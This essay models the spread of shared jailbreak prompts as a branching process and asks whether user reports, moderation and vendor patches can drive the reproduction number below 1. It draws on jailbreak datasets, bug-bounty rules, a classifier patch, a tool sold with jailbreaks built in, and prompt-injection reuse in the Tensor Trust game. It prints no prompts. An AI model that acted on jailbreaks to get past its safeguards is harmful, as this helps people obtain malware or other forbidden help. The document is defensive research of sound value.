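# Can user reports and vendor patches stop the spread of shared jailbreak prompts? An analysis with branching processes

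## Shared jailbreak prompts and the mathematics of branching

A jailbreak prompt is text that gets an AI model to answer requests its developer has trained it to refuse, such as requests for help writing malware. Many developers also filter what goes into the model and what comes out, and jailbreak prompts get around these filters too. People have traded such prompts online since soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collects 1,405 of them from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering roughly the first year.

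A sharer is a person who passes a jailbreak prompt on. Almost every sharer got the prompt from somebody else, so lines drawn from each sharer to their source would form a tree, called a sharing chain. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians studying family names worked out whether a tree like this keeps growing or dies out. Their answer gives a way to judge whether user reports and vendor patches can stop the sharing.

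A reusable jailbreak prompt works on many requests, for other people, in a fresh conversation. A lucky rewording that gets a single answer out of a chatbot is not worth passing on, because it doesn't help people with other questions, and a friend with the same question would rather just have the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 for a single reusable prompt that gets all five forbidden biology questions answered from a clean chat, and OpenAI later doubled the reward. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's Claude models, draws a similar line between narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, and universal ones, which unblock a whole class.

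Sharing a prompt also changes how dangerous it is, even if its wording stays the same. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. One of its four scores measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the highest score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero, so posting a prompt can raise its severity rating.

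Many of the jailbreak prompts in circulation work poorly. Shen and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which a jailbreak prompt gets a forbidden answer, and found five prompts that scored above 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But they also noticed that commenters mostly argued about whether the prompts worked, and that prompts that failed to catch on usually disappeared soon after they were created. More recent success rates are far lower: *PrompTrend* (2025) reports 2.8% for jailbreaks found on Discord and 2.1% for those found on Reddit. The two studies used different models and tests, so their figures do not establish a trend, but they suggest that reliable prompts are scarce, which gives people a reason to share them.

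### Seeing, using and sharing

An exposed user is anyone who sees the prompt. Some exposed users paste it into a chatbot, some pass it on, some do both, and many do neither. Far fewer people seem to share prompts than see them. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it, but they found prompts from 183 accounts.

The use of shared jailbreak prompts is harder to measure. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. They asked whether the chatbot had ever refused a task and, if so, whether the person had then tried to get the answer anyway. About a quarter had tried, often out of curiosity or for fun. But the question was broad enough to count someone who rephrased a request twice and gave up,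 and it did not separate people who used a prompt they had found online from people who improvised. The survey dates from June and July 2024, so it is weak evidence of current habits.

A sharing chain gains a branch only when someone shares the prompt. Reposting a prompt for attention adds a branch even if the poster never tries it, while using it every day without mentioning it to anyone adds harm but no branch. The main quantity in this analysis is the reproduction number, m, which is the average number of new sharers that one sharer produces. Since m measures only spread, it can be low even when people the prompt has already reached are doing a lot of damage.

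### Declining, reporting and patching

An aware user is an exposed user who recognises the prompt as harmful and decides not to pass it on. Declining alone removes one possible branch from the tree, but whoever posted the prompt can still reach everyone else.

An aware user can also report the post to the platform. If moderators take the post down or suspend the account, the sharer reaches fewer people. *The Impact of Effective Participation in Stopping Misinformation* (Gomez, Junior and Rodriguez, 2023) models this difference for false news, comparing aware people who keep quiet with aware people who also stop whoever exposed them. But a report only has this effect if moderators act on it. When Shen and colleagues took their concerns to the security team of FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website, the team had only opened an investigation by the time they wrote. A complaint from a research group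 probably gets more attention than one from an ordinary member.

The remaining option is to report the prompt to the vendor, the company or group that makes the model. The routes vary a good deal:

- Anthropic has published an email address for safety problems in its current models, and it takes cyber jailbreaks from security researchers through HackerOne, a service that handles reports of security flaws.
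- Google's security managers, whom TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes, ask people to send jailbreaks through the feedback button in the product and to keep them out of the company's bounty programme.
- OpenAI runs a public bounty for safety flaws but leaves out jailbreaks that merely produce rude language or facts that any search engine would turn up.

Reporting a jailbreak prompt to a vendor can lead to a patch, which is a change to the model or its filters that makes the prompt fail. The post stays up and people can still copy it, but the patch removes their reason to share it. This applies everywhere at once, including on private servers where no moderator would have seen the post.

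Anthropic's Fable 5 post describes a patch from start to finish. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12, 2026. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches a conversation and blocks harmful requests, and by June 30 it said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms on routine coding work. This is a favorable example, because a government was pressing for the fix and the company had a written description of the technique. The 99% figure applies only to that technique. In an earlier post, Anthropic said it suspects that no vendor can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

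Anthropic could do this because it hosts the model. Every request to Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so a change there reaches every user. For example, the export control order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot patch the copies people already have. The developer publishes the weights, the long list of numbers that make the model work, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. A safer version may come out later, but users can keep the old one for as long as they like, and a prompt that worked on it will keep working. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to four vendors, and by the time they submitted their paper only LMSYS had acknowledged the report. LMSYS makes Vicuna, an open model, so any change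 it made afterwards would have helped only with copies that people had yet to download.

### The Galton-Watson process

In 1873 the British scientist Francis Galton set a puzzle for readers of the *Educational Times*. A large nation settles a district, and every man in it has a different surname. In each generation some percentage of the men have no sons who grow up, some percentage have one, and so on up to five. What proportion of the surnames will have died out after a given number of generations? The puzzle drew one answer, which was hopelessly wrong, and Galton then asked his friend H. W. Watson, a clergyman and mathematician, to take it on, as the two men recount in *Extinction of Families*.

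Replace fathers with sharers and sons with the new sharers they produce, and the puzzle is about prompts. Start with one sharer, who counts as generation zero. The people who pass the prompt on after getting it from that sharer are generation one, those who got it from them are generation two, and so on. Let a₀ be the probability that a sharer produces no new sharers, a₁ the probability of exactly one, a₂ of exactly two. This list of probabilities is the offspring distribution. Abraham and Delmas (2015), in *An introduction to Galton-Watson trees and their local limits*, give the two conditions that make the tree a Galton-Watson process: every individual has the same offspring distribution, and the number of successors one individual has is independent of the number any other has. The reproduction number is the mean of the distribution:

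m = a₁ + 2a₂ + 3a₃ + …

The chain reaches extinction when some generation has nobody in it. To find how likely that is, pack the offspring distribution into a single function, its generating function:

g(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + …

Now let q be the probability that a chain starting from one sharer eventually dies out. If the first sharer produces two new ones, each of them starts a chain of their own, and the whole thing dies only if both of those chains die. They are independent, so that has probability q². With three new sharers it is q³, and with none the chain is already dead. Adding up the cases, each weighted by its probability, gives

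q = a₀ + a₁q + a₂q² + a₃q³ + … = g(q).

So q solves the equation g(x) = x. The value x = 1 is always a solution, because the probabilities in the list add up to 1, but there may be a second solution below 1. The extinction probability is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. Watson's method of calculation shows why. The chance that the chain is dead by generation one is g(0), the chance that it is dead by generation two is g(g(0)), and each further substitution gives the chance for the next generation. These chances rise with each generation but never exceed the smallest solution.

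Watson chose the wrong solution of the equation. In one of the paper's worked examples, a man has five chances at a son, each with probability one in four, so he has 1.25 sons on average. Watson and Galton list the share of surnames extinct after each of the first ten generations as 0.237, 0.346, 0.410, and so on up to 0.527 and 0.533, which is plainly levelling off. Yet Watson found the solution x = 1 and concluded that all surnames eventually disappear, even in a growing population. The correct solution is the smaller one, about 0.553, so around 45% of the names survive. Abraham and Delmas point out that the French mathematician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé knew the right answer in 1845, and some authors put his name before Galton's and Watson's.

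If m is at most 1, extinction is certain, except in the trivial case where every sharer produces exactly one successor and the chain never ends. If m is above 1, the chain has some chance of going on forever. This follows from the shape of g, which curves upwards and passes through the point (1, 1) with slope m. The curve crosses the line y = x to the left of that point exactly when m is above 1.

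"Forever" is an idealisation, since a real prompt eventually runs out of new people to reach. The rule identifies which chains can take off, but many chains above the threshold never do. With Watson's numbers, more than half of all chains die out without any intervention, so the disappearance of a particular prompt is weak evidence that a user's report stopped it.

When m is below 1 there is also a simple formula for cascade size, the total number of sharers in the chain with the first one included. The first sharer produces m new sharers on average, those produce m² between them, then m³, and the sum is

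1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

The average chain has 5 sharers at m = 0.8 and 20 at m = 0.95. Both chains are certain to end, but their sizes vary widely around these averages. In a purely illustrative case where every sharer reaches exactly two people, and each of them passes the prompt on with probability 0.475, m is 0.95. More than a quarter of chains then end with the first sharer, while about 4% run past 100 sharers. If the probability is 0.4 instead, m is 0.8 and only about one chain in four thousand runs past 100. Reducing m therefore helps even when it is already below 1, and getting it just below 1 helps less than "certain extinction" implies.

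In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) tested how well branching processes describe online sharing. They rebuilt the trees of retweets in two datasets and checked whether the offspring distribution stayed the same from one generation to the next. It roughly did, except in the first generations, where the data collection method affected the results. Each retweet led to an average of 0.46 new retweets for tweets about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 0.90 for a collection of shared links, so both were below the threshold. Retweets leave a public record, but jailbreak prompts also travel through private channels that leave no record.

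The model holds the offspring distribution fixed and treats each generation as arriving all at once, and Watson and Galton concede that "it cannot be asserted that these assumptions are correct". The errors may be tolerable for surnames, but a patch breaks the first assumption for jailbreak prompts, because on the day it arrives, passing the prompt on becomes less attractive to all sharers at once. The model also counts time in generations, and a generation might take an hour on a busy server or a month on a quiet one. Reports and patches take calendar time, so we need to know both whether they can bring m below 1 and whether they can do it soon enough to matter.

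## Defining a sharing chain and estimating its reproduction number

Before asking whether reports and patches can push m below 1, an analyst needs a rough estimate of m without them. This would be easy with a complete list of sharers and a record of who supplied the prompt to each one, but the available data are posts from jailbreak communities. Turning posts into chains requires several choices, and some of them can move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

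### When two texts are the same prompt

People often edit a prompt before they pass it on. If the analyst counts only exact copies, every edit ends one chain and starts another. Suppose, for illustration, that m is 1.2 and sharers leave the text unchanged 60% of the time. Each sharer then produces an average of 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 new sharers of the identical text, so every exact wording is certain to die out, while the prompt as a whole may keep spreading.

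Epidemiologists have the same problem with viruses that mutate. *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity from the size distribution* describes a way to estimate the reproduction number from clusters of infections with identical genetic sequences. The method requires the probability that the sequence stays unchanged when one person infects another. In simulations, it stopped working once the reproduction number reached 1 divided by that probability, which would be about 1.67 with the invented figures above. An analyst who counts exact copies of a jailbreak prompt would likewise have to find out how often people pass it on without editing it.

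The alternative is to group similar texts. Shen and colleagues scored the similarity of every pair of their 1,405 prompts by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. They linked pairs that scored above 0.5, then ran an algorithm that looks for densely linked groups and found 131. Two prompts that don't look much alike can end up in the same group if a series of intermediate prompts links them. Similar wording also doesn't show that one prompt came from the other, since two people can adapt the same famous prompt without seeing each other's version.

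Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, tested a grouping rule of this kind on data from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write texts to break into accounts guarded by language models. They sorted 271,378 distinct texts into 121,226 families of near-copies. A research assistant who did not know the study's purpose then compared pairs of texts, and judged all 130 pairs from within a family to be edited copies of each other. The assistant judged the same of all 30 pairs that the rule had put in different families but a slightly looser rule would have joined, so the rule separates some texts that belong together. The number of families ranged from about 99,000 to 164,000 depending on the cut-off. Since any cut-off affects the grouping, it is sensible to estimate m under two or three of them and see how much it changes.

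### Counting sharers and finding their sources

Only new sharers count as offspring, so a sharer who reaches k people has m = kp offspring on average, where p is the fraction who pass the prompt on. A post with 5,000 views and one reposter has one offspring, the same as a private message to a friend who forwards it. Agarwal (2023), in *Limiting behaviour of Branching Processes and Online Social Networks*, uses a similar convention, in which a copy of a post dies when somebody reads it and has offspring if the reader shares it.

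Each person should count once per prompt, because an analyst who counts posts could mistake one active user for a chain. The most active account in Shen's data, for example, refined and shared 36 jailbreak prompts across three Discord servers over 250 days. Agarwal points out that as a post circulates, more and more forwards go to people who have already received it, so the effective number of forwards falls until sharing stops. An m measured in a prompt's first week is therefore probably too high for its third month.

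Working out who got the prompt from whom is harder. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) used a workable rule for links on Twitter. They assumed that each person who posted a link got it from whichever account they followed had posted it most recently. If none had, they counted the person as the start of a new chain. Many users credit their source by name, and when the team checked the rule against these credits, it was right about 95% of the time.

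The rule depends on knowing who follows whom. On a Discord server or a Reddit forum, every member can see every post, so naming the most recent poster as the source would often be a guess. When the real source is hidden from the analyst, as in a private message, the sharer appears to start a new chain, which splits one chain into two and lowers the estimate of m.

Merging separate chains has the opposite effect. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, reanalysed 125 clusters of monkeypox cases from the Democratic Republic of Congo. In some clusters, more than one person had caught the virus from a source outside the cluster, such as an animal. Treating each of these clusters as a single chain raised the estimated reproduction number. They concluded that identifying the independent starts correctly matters more than tracing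 every later link. With prompts, an independent start occurs when somebody finds the text through a search engine or a news story.

### Estimating m in three ways

An analyst who has whole trees can estimate the reproduction number directly by adding up the sharers in each generation across all chains and dividing each total by the one before. Gleeson and colleagues used this method to get their retweet figures of 0.46 and 0.90, from 7,736 and 39,547 trees. Their first ratio was too high in both cases, partly because the datasets excluded tweets that nobody had retweeted.

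This error can be large. Suppose the number of new sharers each sharer produces follows a Poisson distribution, which is what results when many people each have a small, independent chance of sharing. At m = 0.5, about 61% of sharers produce no new sharers. If the records omit first sharers who produced none, the rest have 1.27 successors on average, and a prompt that is dying out appears to be spreading. The ratio of the second generation to the first doesn't have this problem, so the analyst can start the estimate there.

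Gleeson's team took two other precautions that are harder to copy here, because Shen's entire collection involves only 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts. The team used only trees that began in the first half of the collection period, so that late starters would not appear to have died out early. They also excluded generations with fewer than 1,000 retweets in total, because the ratios became erratic.

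A second method needs no links at all. When m is below 1, the average cascade size is 1/(1 − m), a formula that *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* also gives for outbreaks of disease. Turned around, it becomes

m = 1 − 1/(average cascade size).

Using only chain sizes loses surprisingly little information. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith estimated the reproduction number of monkeypox once from chain sizes alone and once from full contact tracing, and both methods gave 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.42.

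The formula is sensitive to what the analyst fails to see:

- With few chains the estimate tends to come out low. If the true average is 5, m is 0.8. A sample average of 3 gives 0.67 and a sample average of 7 gives 0.86, so bad luck in one direction costs more than good luck in the other gains.
- Sharers missing at random make chains look shorter and pull m down.
- Finding one post and then hunting for everything connected to it pushes m up, because this turns up most of the big chains and misses many of the small ones.
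- Chains that are still running look smaller than they will become. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* adjusts its calculation for clusters cut short by the end of data collection.

Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found their estimates fairly robust when at least 80% of cases were visible. We can't assume that level of visibility for jailbreak prompts, because so much of the sharing happens on private servers.

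The formula also can never give an answer above 1, however good the data. Suppose a prompt has m = 2 and Poisson sharing. About 20% of its chains die out by chance, and those chains are statistically identical to chains with m = 0.41. An analyst who excludes the chains that are still running will therefore conclude that the prompt is well below the threshold, when the true value is twice the threshold. The formula is safe to use only if the analyst already has other reasons to think that m is below 1.

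The third method uses timing. Let T be the typical time between a sharer's post and the posts of the people who got the prompt from it. Every T days, the number of new sharers is multiplied by m, so if that number grows at a rate r per day,

m = e^(rT).

The estimate of m depends heavily on T. If the daily number of new sharers doubled every week, for example, m would be 1.10 with a T of one day and 9.8 with a T of 23 days. The method is better for judging whether m is above or below 1, because a growing count implies an m above 1 whatever T is, provided the growth comes from the chain. A news story about a prompt can send many people to look for it, and the count then rises even though none of them got it from an earlier sharer. While a prompt is still growing, measured values of T also tend to be too short, because slow responses to recent posts have not happened yet, and this pulls the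 estimate of m towards 1.

All three methods give biased estimates if the analyst picks chains because they are famous. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter* reports a large upward bias in estimates of m from simulated outbreaks whose true value was 0.5. Few outbreaks with an m of 0.5 get large, and those that do have spread unusually far by chance, which inflates the estimate. A study of the best-known jailbreak prompts would overestimate m for the same reason.

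### The 2023 baseline

Shen and colleagues' dataset, which covers December 2022 to December 2023, is still the fullest public record of jailbreak sharing. Of its 803 accounts, 632 (78.7%) shared a jailbreak prompt only once, while 28 kept sharing for more than 100 days and averaged nine prompts each.

About 91% of the 131 groups were small, with fewer than nine prompts. On average, a small group involved two accounts on two sources and lasted 42 days, while a large group involved 24 accounts on seven sources and lasted 208 days. Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and took another 23 days on average to reach prompt-collection websites. One group's prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites, and the authors suspect that members held them back deliberately.

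The size formula gives m = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 for two accounts per group and m = 1 − 1/24 = 0.96 for 24 accounts. Neither estimate can be trusted, so we can't conclude from them that ordinary prompts have an m of about 0.5 or that successful ones are close to the threshold.

The main problem is that the split into small and large groups uses their final sizes, which are outcomes of the sharing process. A single process with one value of m produces many small chains and a few large ones, so sorting them by size and applying the formula to each set will always give a low m and a high m. Pooling the groups avoids this and gives an average size of about four accounts, which puts m near 0.75.

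That estimate leaves out the chains of size one, which the formula needs. The averages imply that the 131 groups together involve fewer than 600 accounts, even allowing for rounding, but 803 accounts shared jailbreak prompts. So at least 200 accounts must have shared only prompts that belonged to no group, presumably because nothing similar to them turned up. Counting each of these accounts as its own chain brings the average down to about two accounts per chain and m back to about 0.5. This is rough arithmetic on rounded averages, but it shows that including or omitting prompts nobody copied can change the estimate by a third.

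Some errors bias the estimate in the other direction. The collection covers 14 sources, so it misses prompts people shared privately, and three of the 11 largest groups were still active when collection ended in December 2023. The groups are based on similar wording, so some probably merge separate chains. There is no good way to estimate the net effect of these errors. The data are compatible with an m of 0.5, but they do not rule out that m was above 1 for a few prompts for a while.

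The main source of prompts in the dataset also changed. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreak prompts. From September, more than 75% came from websites such as FlowGPT. Part of this shift may come from what FlowGPT's users labelled a jailbreak. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) relabelled 2,674 entries from Shen's published data and threw out 1,036 of them, all from FlowGPT, as role-play scenarios written for a single purpose. People can copy such a prompt, but it isn't reusable in the sense that matters here.

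Piet's team also tracked popularity another way, using votes on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted prompts up or down. The team reconstructed daily vote counts for 76 reusable prompts from 188 snapshots of the site that the Internet Archive had saved between February and December 2023. To get realistic data for training a jailbreak detector, they simulated novices, who pick prompts in proportion to their total votes, and experienced users, who pick whichever prompt is gaining votes fastest.

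Votes record people who never post. But a vote indicates that someone tried or liked the prompt, and is weak evidence of whether they passed it on. JailbreakChat also listed prompts in order of votes, so prompts that were already popular got more attention. For each prompt, Piet and colleagues discarded the data from before the day its votes peaked. That suited their purpose, but an analyst estimating growth would have to go back to the snapshots, because the discarded data cover the period when votes were growing.

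### One post with thousands of readers

A prompt can reach the same large number of people through one widely seen post or through many people who each pass it to a few others. Goel and colleagues studied both patterns on Twitter, using about a billion separate introductions of news stories, videos, pictures and petitions. The average cascade had 1.3 posts, including the original. About 99% of all posts came from the person who introduced the item or from someone who got it directly from that person.

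Only about one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts. For these, the team calculated structural virality, the average number of links between two randomly chosen people in the tree. If everybody got the item from one source, any two of them are two links apart, so the measure is close to 2. A long chain with many branches scores much higher. The median for images and videos stayed below 3 even among cascades with 10,000 posts or more. Petitions scored between 7 and 8, about the same as a tree with three or four generations. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports that broadcasting also dominates the largest cascades on the Chinese platform Weibo. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goldstein, Watts and Goel, 2012) reports very similar patterns across seven online domains, including games and communication tools, so this is unlikely to be specific to Twitter.

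The size formula is misleading for broadcasts. Suppose 300 people copy a prompt from one popular post and repost it, but nobody copies it from them. The cascade size is 301, so the formula gives m = 0.997, which misleadingly suggests that the prompt was close to spreading without limit. The generation ratios are 300 and then 0. Every copy came directly from the original post, so removing that post early would have prevented nearly all of the spread.

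Many people can copy a prompt from a prompt-collection website and use it without having any reason to post it elsewhere. If jailbreak sharing did move to such sites, the reproduction number m may have fallen even as the number of users grew.

### Uneven sharing

Less extreme unevenness also matters. The number of offspring per sharer is usually modeled with a negative binomial distribution, which has a mean and a dispersion parameter that describes how evenly offspring are spread across sharers. The distribution approaches a Poisson distribution as the dispersion becomes very high. When the dispersion is low, most sharers produce no offspring and a few produce many. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put the dispersion for COVID-19 at about 0.1, which implies that around 10% of infected people caused 80% of further infections.

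The generating function of this distribution, with mean m and dispersion d, is

g(x) = (1 + (m/d)(1 − x))^(−d).

The extinction probability q again solves g(q) = q. Here are the results for m = 2:

| | Poisson | Negative binomial, dispersion 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharers who produce nobody | 14% | 74% |
| Chains that die out | 20% | 89% |

Both prompts are well above the threshold. When sharing is uneven, though, nearly nine in ten chains die out without intervention, and the rest survive because a prolific sharer happens to receive the prompt early. A prompt's disappearance is therefore even weaker evidence that a report stopped it.

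Uneven transmission also makes it harder to tell whether an intervention changed anything. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith simulated pairs of datasets with the same reproduction number and tested for a difference between them. With 100 simulated chains and the dispersion estimated from the data, the test wrongly found a difference 5% of the time, as intended. When they assumed that transmission was more even than it really was, the false positive rate rose to 11% or 16%, depending on the assumption. Comparing sharing chains before and after a patch carries the same risk.

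Shen's account figures do not measure the dispersion for jailbreak prompts. The 28 persistent accounts shared many different prompts, which is not the same as having many people pass on one prompt. Missing data also tend to hide unevenness, because its clearest sign is a high proportion of chains with a single sharer, and collections miss those chains.

The threshold for m is 1 only if k is the average reach of the people who become sharers, not of all members. People with many contacts are more likely to come across a prompt, and they reach more people than the average member when they share it. Goel and colleagues give the standard result for random networks that, if k is averaged over all members, the threshold for kp is 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the number of contacts divided by its average. If the standard deviation is twice the average (an illustrative value),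 the threshold is 0.2 instead of 1.

### Current channels and jailbreaks for sale

Sharing has spread across more platforms since 2023. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* summarises work by Open Measures, which tracks threats across online platforms. People discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell things on Telegram. They use X for promotion and often link to Discord from there, although the report's author describes that part as more an impression than a finding from data. One chain may therefore cross four platforms, with a link missing from the analyst's data at each crossing.

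Some jailbreaks now reach users without being shared. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks describe an actor called Trim, who posted a jailbreak tutorial on a Russian-language forum on March 31 (Mascellino, 2026, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*). By June 21, Trim was offering a commercial tool for finding weaknesses in websites, with the jailbreaks built in. The customer enters a web address and gets a report.

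Every reader of the tutorial was an exposed user who could pass it on. The tool's customers never need to see a prompt, so they can pass on only a recommendation. Trim offered the first 50 testers free access, and nothing they did with the tool would be counted in m. Unlike a hobbyist on Reddit, the seller also has a reason to keep the prompt secret. Shen's team noticed an early form of this in 2023, when people started to package prompts and models together on websites and advertise them on the forums. A low m for a prompt may therefore mean that people have lost interest in it, or that somebody is making money from it.

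### How often people reuse an attack they have seen

All these estimates are inferred from posts, so they provide little information about p, the fraction of exposed users who pass a prompt on. The best evidence comes from the Tensor Trust game, because it records exposure directly. Each player protects a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model, and other players submit texts to try to make the model grant access. Every player has an attack history that shows the full text of each attack, the model's reply and whether the attack worked. A player whose account has been robbed therefore has a copy of the successful attack.

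Chen and colleagues analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Each time a player received a new text, they drew up to five comparison texts that other players had sent to similar accounts in the previous 24 hours and that had not reached this player. They then checked which texts the player used against somebody else within a week:

| Text | Used within a week |
|---|---|
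| Received, and it broke the player's defence | 10.0% |
| Received, and it failed | 0.72% |
| Circulating at the time, but not received | 0.03% |

The comparison group controls for the possibility that everybody was using the same popular texts anyway. After adjustment for the player, the time and the text's popularity, a successful attack was still 8.8 to 10 percentage points more likely to be reused than a comparison text. Within the first two weeks, 81% of the reuse of successful attacks happened on the first day.

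Almost all reuse came from players who were already attacking others. Receiving a successful attack instead of a failed one raised the chance of reuse by 0.4 percentage points among players who had attacked nobody in the past week, and by 17.4 points among those who had made 50 or more attacks that week. Of the 3,244 players who ever attacked others, only six began with a text they had received.

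The game data give a rough estimate of m. In 3,896 cases, a player received a text before using it for the first time, and in 18% of these the text had already passed through at least one other recipient in the same way. If each generation of reusers is a constant fraction m of the one before, then m is also the share of reusers in the second generation or later, which is about 0.18. The longest chain ran through seven players. The estimate covers only texts that match apart from capital letters and spacing, so it leaves out players who made other edits before using a text.

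The victims also improved their defences. When an account's owner came back within a week of a break-in, they changed their defence in 78% of cases and used the same family of attacks on somebody else in 45%. Chen's team followed 203 break-ins where they could compare attack success rates before and after the change with those against other defenders over the same period. Attacks from the same family became 24.5 percentage points less successful against the changed defence than against the other defenders, relative to their earlier success rates. The drop was 47.4 points when only the exact text counted as the same attack, and 16.5 points under the loosest definition of a family. The players chose when to change their defences, so some of the difference may have other causes.

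The attacks in the game are prompt injections, which are aimed at somebody else's AI system and reach their targets whether or not the targets want them, while jailbreak prompts usually go to people who are looking for one. Using a text against another player in the game also shows it to that player, so every use is a share. Someone who uses a jailbreak prompt in a private chat shows it to nobody else and has to decide separately to pass it on, which suggests that the game overstates p. On the other hand, jailbreak forums attract people who want to discuss prompts, and a repost there can earn approval. The players also had motives that jailbreak users lack, since attacks won virtual money and a third of reuses included an attack on the player who had sent the text. The game also used models from 2023, and its rules allowed attacks.

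The strong dependence of reuse on success may carry over to jailbreak prompts. Based on the raw rates, a text that fails is 93% less likely to be reused than one that works. In the strictest comparison, which adjusts for the text, the defence and the attacker, the reduction is closer to 80%. If people treat jailbreak prompts the same way, a patch that makes a prompt fail would remove most of the sharing along with most of the harm. If p is 10%, the raw rate for texts that work, a sharer has to reach more than 10 people to keep a chain going, compared with about 140 if p is 0.72%, the raw rate for texts that fail.

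## Calculating what refusing to share and stopping the sharer achieve

The figures of 10 and 140 people are based on the Tensor Trust game and on the assumption that anyone who doesn't pass a text on leaves it alone. Some of those people might report it instead. Gomez and colleagues, whose preprint came out in the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* in March 2024, analysed one model for each behaviour.

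Aware users who only decline to share are passive refusers. Those who also stop the person who exposed them are active stoppers.

### When aware users only decline

If the k people a sharer reaches decide independently, each with probability p of passing the prompt on, the number of new sharers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin. Its average is, as before,

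m = pk.

The chain can survive only if p is above 1/k. The extinction probability is the smallest solution of

(1 − p + px)^k = x.

With k = 5 and p = 0.4, for example, m is 2 and about 11% of chains die out.

Giving every exposed user the same p is a simplification. Gleeson and colleagues compared two explanations of their Twitter data. In one, every follower was equally likely to retweet. In the other, someone who followed twice as many accounts was half as likely to retweet any particular tweet, because more tweets competed for their attention. The second explanation fitted the data better. If members of busy servers are distracted in the same way, communities with a large k will tend to have a small p, and m will not grow in proportion to reach.

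The same reasoning gives a rule for any measure that prevents sharing. If the measure removes a fraction f of the new sharers that each sharer would otherwise have produced, the reproduction number falls to

m(1 − f).

Zhao, Chong and colleagues (2022) use this rule for disease control in *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease*. To bring m below 1, f must exceed 1 − 1/m, which is 17% for a prompt with m = 1.2, 50% for m = 2 and 75% for m = 4. For the prompt with m = 4, an f of exactly 75% reduces m to 1, where the cascade is certain to die out but its average size is infinite. An f of 80% reduces m to 0.8, giving an average of 5 sharers, and an f of 90% reduces m to 0.4, giving an average of 1.7.

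The rule gives the new average, but the chance that a chain dies out also depends on who gets removed. Take a prompt with m = 4 and Poisson sharing, and remove half of the new sharers in two different ways:

- Half of the people who would have passed the prompt on lose interest. About 20% of chains die out.
- Moderators silence half of all sharers before anyone sees their posts, and never touch the other half. About 60% of chains die out.

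In both cases m is 2. A chain is most likely to die out at the start, when it has only one or two sharers, and completely silencing one of them can end it. The difference disappears once m is below 1, because every chain then dies out and the average cascade size depends only on m.

### When every aware user stops the sharer

In the active model, a sharer reaches people one at a time, up to a maximum of k. The first aware user stops the sharer, so nobody after that sees the prompt from this source. Go through the audience in order:

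1. The first person becomes a sharer with probability p.
2. The second person sees the prompt only if the first passed it on, so the second becomes a sharer with probability p × p = p².
3. The third person sees it only if both of the others passed it on, which makes the probability p³. The pattern continues up to p^k for the last person.

The average number of new sharers is the sum of these probabilities:

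m = p + p² + p³ + … + p^k = p(1 − p^k)/(1 − p).

The table shows how the offspring distribution changes when k = 5 and p = 0.4.

| New sharers | Passive model | Active model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 60% |
| 1 | 26% | 24% |
| 2 | 35% | 10% |
| 3 | 23% | 4% |
| 4 | 8% | 2% |
| 5 | 1% | 1% |
| Average (m) | 2.0 | 0.66 |

In the passive model, a sharer almost always finds at least one successor among five people. In the active model, 60% of sharers are stopped by the first person they reach. Each sharer there has an average of 0.66 successors, so extinction is certain and the expected cascade size is 1/(1 − 0.66) = 2.94. By the fifth generation, 95% of chains in the active model have ended, compared with 11% in the passive model.

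A larger audience helps the sharer much less than it does in the passive model. Each extra person adds a smaller term to the sum than the last, so m stays below p/(1 − p) for every k. If p is one half, the sum is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never reaches 1. Even with an unlimited audience, the sharer would then gain only one new sharer on average before someone stopped them. Extinction is therefore certain for every k once at least half of exposed users are aware.

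If fewer than half are aware, the chain can survive when

k > log(2p − 1)/log p − 1.

At p = 0.6, a reach of three people is enough to push m above 1. At p = 0.51, it takes a reach of five, and m cannot exceed 1.04 even with millions of readers. In the passive model, a reach of 100 would give m = 51 at the same p.

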